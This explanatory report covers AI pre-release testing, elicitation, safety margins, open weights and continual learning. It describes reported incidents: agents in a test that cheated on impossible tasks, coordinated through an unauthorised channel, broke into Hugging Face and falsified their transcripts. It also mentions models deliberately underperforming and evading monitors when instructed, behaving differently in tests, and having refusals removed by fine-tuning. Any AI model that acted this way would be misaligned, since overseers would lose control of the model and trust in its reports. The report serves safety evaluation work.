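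A test score should be reported with the benchmark's version as well as the date. Buchanan and colleagues found faults in 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks. After they corrected the faults, some agents' scores rose by up to 12 points, although the ranking hardly changed. Comparing scores from before and after the corrections would have made an unchanged agent seem to have improved.

A complete statement can still be short. For the invented example, it might read: "Model A (checkpoint of November 3, 2026) solved 70 of 100 tasks in scaffold Y, version 2.4, with a 95% margin of error of 9 points. The model had a command line and a file editor, no internet access and an empty memory store at the start of each task. It made one attempt per task, with a limit of one hour and 2 million tokens. We ran the test on December 1, 2026, with version 1.2 of the benchmark."

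## Consequences for risk assessment

Before releasing a powerful model, developers and outside testers check whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computers, and whether it could act against its operators. The tests take days or weeks, and people may then use the model for a year or more. Fixed weights give some reason to expect the results to hold for that long, but the danger a model poses also depends on what surrounds it, such as agent scaffolding.

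### What testing before release assumes

Testers measure what a checkpoint can do, and the company then releases that checkpoint. Because use does not change its weights, the test results still apply to the model people are using. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that government testing institutes depend on this argument, because their reports cover only the model they received.

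The argument covers the weights and nothing else. For the results to carry over to a real system, several other things have to match:

| What has to match | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|
| Tools | Testers give the model a command line, and a user later connects it to laboratory robots |
| Permissions | The tested agent drafts payments, and the product sends them |
| Memory | Each test starts with an empty store, and a customer's agent has a year of notes |
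| Scaffold | Testers use a simple loop, and the product can start hundreds of subagents |
| Elicitation | Testers try prompts for two weeks, and users share better ones for a year |

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. Completing a dangerous task in one scaffold proves that a model can do it, but failing is weaker evidence that it can't, because users can try everything the testers tried and more. Apart from luck, users' best result will be at least as good as the testers'. A failure is therefore reassuring only if the testers' elicitation was at least as strong as any that users will manage while the model is available.

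The results of a risk assessment can also depend on which safeguards are active during testing. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several versions of OpenAI's model that shared one underlying checkpoint but had different protections against biological misuse. In a test about evading biological screening, the model refused every request with the full production safeguards, but an early version rarely refused when the separate filtering software was switched off. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every time, even without the filters. Testing only with the full safeguards would have missed the early version's weakness because the filters masked it.

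SecureBio also tested a version without any biological safeguards, which gives the best estimate of what the model can do. The production version shows what an ordinary customer can get from it. A risk assessment needs both figures, because someone may find a way around the safeguards.

### How risk can rise while the weights stay the same

Suppose the bookkeeper's firm uses a model to read invoices and list the amounts due. The model misreads one account number in 10,000, and an employee catches the mistake before paying. The firm then lets the model act as an agent and make the payments itself. At the same error rate, with 50,000 invoices a month, about five payments a month now go to the wrong account. A test of the model's reading accuracy would give the same result before and after the change.

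Deliberate misuse can become easier in a similar way. Someone may write a better scaffold, publish a useful set of instructions or connect the model to a new database. A prompt injection or a planted memory can turn an agent's existing abilities against its user. As prices fall, an attack that takes 10,000 attempts may be too expensive one year and affordable the next.

The world around the model also changes. A model's advice on attacking a certain program is harmless while nobody uses the program but becomes dangerous if hospitals adopt it. An old checkpoint can therefore need a new risk assessment even if nobody has found a better way to use it.

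### Measuring gains in training compute

It is hard to compare a new tool that improves a mathematics score with a prompt that improves a programming score. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. They defined it like this:

1. Train a model as efficiently as possible with an amount of computing power C, and measure its score.
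2. Add the improvement, such as a tool or a scaffold, and measure the new score.
3. Estimate the computing power C′ that would have produced the new score without the improvement.

The gain is C′ / C. If giving a model a web browser raises its score on a test as much as training it with five times the compute would, the browser has a gain of 5 on that test.

Davidson and colleagues worked from other researchers' published results, which often allowed only a minimum estimate of the gain. For example, Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights, was trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those tests was equivalent to a more than 20-fold increase in training compute.

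These are some of their other estimates:

| Method | Gain | One-off cost, as a share of training compute | Computing power per use, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to use a web browser | Over 13 on factual questions | About 0.01% | The same |
| A prompt to reason step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| An agent that plans and learns from its mistakes | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
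| A trained checker that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |

The browser training changed the model's weights, so it produced a new checkpoint. The prompt and the agent did not change the weights, so anyone with ordinary access to the model could have used that prompt and agent.

The low cost of fine-tuning matters for regulation because far more organisations could afford to improve a model like GPT-4 than to train one. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the compute that trained GPT-4. Fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% of the original training, or under $500,000 for a model of that size, and sometimes less than 0.01%, or under $5,000.

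A gain of 20 on one test means that a model does as well on that test as one with 20 times the training compute, not that it is as capable overall. A calculator, for example, improves a model's arithmetic but not its translation. The method that taught models to follow instructions had a gain of over 3,900 on instruction following but none on many other language tests. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate, but thought the estimates together gave a fair idea of the typical benefit.

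### How large a safety margin should be

Because later improvements are likely, Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, in which protective measures start below the capability level considered dangerous. Their unit allows a rough calculation of this starting point. If, to use invented numbers, models become dangerous at 10²⁶ operations of training compute and users will probably find improvements with a gain of 5, the measures should start at 10²⁶ / 5, or 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

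If users find two such improvements and the gains multiply, the figure drops to 4 × 10²⁴. If the second improvement only fixes errors that the first has already fixed, the figure stays at 2 × 10²⁵. The size of the buffer depends heavily on how gains combine, which Davidson and colleagues did not know.

Newer evidence suggests that the gain still available from better scaffolding depends on how good the existing scaffold is. In the tests described earlier, rewriting a minimal scaffold raised scores a lot, while METR found no significant benefit from replacing its own competent scaffolds with commercial ones.

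Developers have also built several of the 2023 methods into training. Current models already reason step by step and use web browsers, so users can't get those gains again by adding the methods themselves. For a well-tested 2026 model, the remaining gain on ordinary tasks is probably smaller than the 2023 table suggests. This is less reassuring for specialised dangerous tasks, because testers have had less practice building good scaffolds for them. The large differences between specialist and general scaffolds on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard show that testing with a general scaffold can substantially underestimate a model's abilities.

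### Released weights

When a company keeps the weights on its own servers, it can watch for misuse, close accounts, add filters and withdraw the model. Publishing the weights removes these options. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without filters or monitoring, in any scaffold, and can train it further. Cursor, for example, further trained the published weights of Kimi K2.5 to build Composer 2.5, for ordinary commercial reasons.

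Further training can also remove a model's tendency to refuse requests. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that a model stores the effects of its safety training in the same weights as its abilities, with nothing to protect one from changes to the other. It warns that a model that learns from its users could have its safety training damaged by accident. If the weights are published, someone can also cause this damage deliberately.

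Deleting a model's weights from a website doesn't delete the copies people have already downloaded. If researchers discover a dangerous use a year later, the developer can publish a safer version but can't make anyone switch to it.

Testing before release is therefore harder for models with published weights. The developer of a model behind an API has to anticipate only what users can do before the next assessment, and can respond if the estimate proves wrong. For published weights, the estimate has to cover every scaffold and every kind of fine-tuning that people may use for as long as the model remains useful. The most relevant test uses a version that has had its refusals removed and been trained further on the dangerous task, because a determined person would build that version.

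Publication does let researchers anywhere test exactly the same weights and repeat each other's work without relying on the company for access. They may find a danger sooner, but they can only respond to it by other means, such as fixing the software that the model can attack.

### When a model learns after the test

In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued that today's tests would stop working if models began to learn from their users. It imagines a coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then updates its weights after every interaction. Over six months, three things could go wrong:

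- The assistant learns about attack methods from security researchers who discuss them for good reasons, so it becomes more capable than the report states.
- Many people who object to a refusal turn out to have a legitimate purpose. The assistant learns to refuse less often, including when the purpose is bad.
- It learns to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask, and becomes more cautious when it meets them than it is with ordinary users.

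Even without an attacker, the report would describe a model that no longer existed. Constant testing would not fully solve the problem, because the assistant would also learn from the tests and might get better at passing them without becoming safer.

The Initiative offers four possible responses and stresses that none is fully developed.

| Proposal | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
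| Drift limits | The model has to stay within a set distance of the version that passed, or face new tests | A small average change can hide a large one on rare requests |
| Update logs | The developer records what the model learned and when | A list of training examples does not show their combined effect |
| Separated components | One part of the model holds safety behaviour and stays fixed, and another part learns | The learning part can still alter what the whole model does |
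| Continuous certification | Regulators monitor the model's behaviour in real time instead of approving it once | They need constant access and the staff to use it |

Adapters already provide a simple form of separation, but an attached adapter can change the model's answers to any request. Freezing the weights that hold refusal behaviour would not be enough to preserve that behaviour if new weights could counteract them.

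The Initiative accepts that learning of this kind has not reached frontier models, and considers it a long way off. Companies release separate checkpoints and can test each one before release. This answers much of the argument, but less of it as releases become more frequent.

SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, and delivered its final report 18 days later, on November 13. Cursor can release a checkpoint about every five hours, or about 86 in 18 days. A thorough report on the first checkpoint would arrive long after customers had stopped using it, so each checkpoint can get only a quick test.

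Quick tests can also miss a slow decline in refusals. Suppose the first checkpoint refuses 99% of harmful requests, and each update lowers that rate by half a percentage point. A 400-request test has a standard error of about half a point at that level, so comparing each checkpoint with the previous one would show nothing unusual. After ten updates the rate would be 94%, and a comparison with the first checkpoint would show the decline clearly. A developer who releases often should therefore keep a thoroughly tested checkpoint as a reference, compare every new one with it, and repeat the thorough tests at regular intervals.

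The Initiative also places too much trust in tests of fixed models, because it treats a test as valid until the next update to the weights. An agent that has collected notes for six months may behave very differently from the one the testers saw, even though its weights are the same. An operator can delete a harmful note from the memory store, but only after recognizing that it is harmful. Drift limits and logs would be useful for memory stores and scaffolds today, and they are easier to apply there than to weights because people can read the changes.

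### What companies and the EU require

Company policies differ in how they deal with improvements made after a test. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly available models. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

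The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines High and Critical capability levels. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes a passage in which OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

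Companies can use the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models. OpenAI (2026) published a document in May explaining how its practices fit the code and California's law on frontier AI.

| | Anthropic's policy | OpenAI's framework | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
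| Scaffolds and tools | Leaves the choice of tests to each report | Covers agent systems as well as models | Tests should match the tools and scaffolds expected in use |
| Elicitation | Each report has to present and explain its evidence | One round gives only a lower bound | Should match what realistic misusers could achieve, and guard against models that underperform on purpose |
| Later improvements | Regular reports return to every public model | Frequent automated tests, with occasional deeper ones | Safety margins should allow for them |
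| Trigger for a new assessment | The calendar, a much more capable public model or a riskier internal one | A new frontier model, a new agent system or a major change in how OpenAI offers an old one | Signs that the old assessment no longer holds, such as new tools or further training, and usually at least every six months for the most capable models |

An outside programmer might publish a scaffold that makes an existing model much better at finding security flaws. None of Anthropic's triggers for analysis between reports explicitly covers this case, so the analysis might wait for the next Risk Report, up to six months later. The EU code covers it more directly, because the company would have reason to doubt its earlier assessment. But the company has to notice the scaffold first, and it could miss one built by a criminal group, which would not publish it.

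Anthropic's regular reports have a different advantage in that the company produces them whether or not anyone has noticed a change. Anthropic says it can't yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so its policy calls for strong arguments instead of fixed scores. This lets the company adopt better methods quickly but also leaves more to its own judgment.

### How recent system cards handle elicitation

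OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity "with the right tools and access", so the rating already assumes a capable scaffold. Many of the card's safety tests leave out the production safeguards so that the results describe the model's own behaviour.

A model that refuses a question in a test of dangerous knowledge may still know the answer. OpenAI therefore counts refusals as successes, according to aQuote in *GPT 6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 15 wrong and refuses 25, its raw score is 60% and its adjusted score is 85%. The adjusted score is the most the model could have scored on that particular test without refusing. A new scaffold with better tools could still raise it by turning some of the 15 wrong answers into right ones.

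The adjustment can also distort comparisons, because a model that refuses more often gets a higher adjusted score even if it has learned nothing. The commentary on the card suggests that a few of Astra's large gains came from the adjustment.

On September 29, less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI added to Astra's card an appendix about dots, a set of always-on agents that run on the same model. This is sensible, because an agent that works all day without supervision creates risks that a chatbot does not. On October 7, OpenAI published separate tests for an update to two smaller models in *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). Cards for GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2 followed on October 26 and November 17, so testers had to assess several new versions within a few weeks.

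### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how this happened. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox and meant to work alone. Faults in the test made some agents' tasks impossible, and those agents looked for ways to cheat. They noticed that a software service they all used let them leave messages for one another.

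About 1,200 agents joined this improvised message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. They divided up the work, and one agent coordinated hundreds of others. Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments that produced information for the group. METR found that together they reached milestones none could have reached alone. About 700 took part in the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

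METR's explanation doesn't depend on any change to the weights. The board acted as a shared memory, so a discovery by one agent soon appeared in the contexts of many others. A careful test of one agent in a sealed sandbox could have described that agent accurately without predicting what the group would do.

The number of agents matters even before they communicate. If each agent independently has a probability p of finding a forbidden channel, the probability that at least one of N agents finds it is

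1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If p were 0.1%, an invented figure, a single agent would almost never find the channel. The probability that at least one agent finds it would be about 70% among 1,200 agents and over 99.99% among 10,000. Once one agent has posted directions, the others can follow them instead of finding the channel by chance.

The agents also depended on access, because they could not have cooperated without a service that connected their sandboxes. Fixing that weakness would have made them less dangerous without any change to the models. OpenAI reports that it has since tightened isolation, added monitoring that alerts staff who can stop the agents, and required alignment tests before it uses a new model internally.

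Most of the activity came from a model that pre-release testing would not have covered in time. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes this model as an internal prototype that the company never intended to release. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, estimates in a summary of METR's report that the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The agents did the damage during a test, so the usual division between testing and a later, riskier period of use did not apply.

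The investigation had limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and analysed more than a thousand very long transcripts using AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential material, although METR states that, except where noted, the removals were not important to its conclusions. The investigation did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were.

### What fixed weights offer

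Fixed weights let testers retest the same model. On September 22, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health test because the earlier run had used the wrong settings. If the model had kept learning after release, testers could not have told from a new run whether a change in scores came from the settings or from the learning.

Testers can also give an old model a new test. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test that measures whether an agent given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The comparison was possible because Sol's weights were still available.

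A model that passes n independent trials without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 300 trials without a failure, the limit is about 1%, which would mean 100 failures among 10,000 agents. OpenAI cautions that having no failures in these tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

After an incident, investigators can load the saved checkpoint and examine the same model that acted. They can restore the context an agent had at a certain moment and, because sampling is random, run the model many times to see how often it makes the same choice. They can then remove one message and repeat the runs to find out whether that message made the difference.

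This work needs an accurate record of the context. In the Hugging Face case, agents had found a way to make their transcripts show a different command from the one they ran. METR found such false entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. A record that agents can't change is therefore as important to an investigation as the saved weights.

Finally, a company can return to an earlier checkpoint, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in about a day. This stops the newer model from causing further harm but doesn't undo what it has already done. Stolen data is not recovered, and harmful notes remain in the memory store, where the older model may read them. When a group of agents acts quickly, the ability to stop every run and cut off access within minutes may matter more than having a safer checkpoint ready.

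### A fixed model can behave differently in a test

Fixed weights give the same probabilities for the same input, but a test and a real task are different inputs. If a prompt contains signs of a test, such as an artificial company name or an unusually convenient password, the model may respond more cautiously than it would on a real task. The test result may then not apply to deployment, even though the weights are the same.

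OpenAI calls a model's reasoning about how it will be graded or monitored "metagaming", and treats it as a limitation of its alignment tests. It also found that Astra could deliberately do worse on a test without being detected when instructed to. This shows that Astra can do so, but not that it does so unprompted, and OpenAI's other tests found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. Still, those tests would be less informative if a model did use this ability.

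More realistic tests reduce the problem, because tasks based on real work contain fewer signs of a test than invented ones do. OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But some dangerous situations are too rare or too harmful to copy from real work, so testers have to invent them.

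Monitoring can catch what tests miss because it examines the model during real use. OpenAI now monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools. But the same system card reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when instructed to carry out sabotage.

Another approach, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests, is to identify the internal features that produce refusals and check that they survive each update. This could reveal damage before the model's behaviour changes, but current methods are not ready to track a model whose weights keep changing. Fixed weights make the task easier because a feature that researchers find in a checkpoint remains there. Researchers would still have to show that the feature becomes active in real use as well as in the laboratory.
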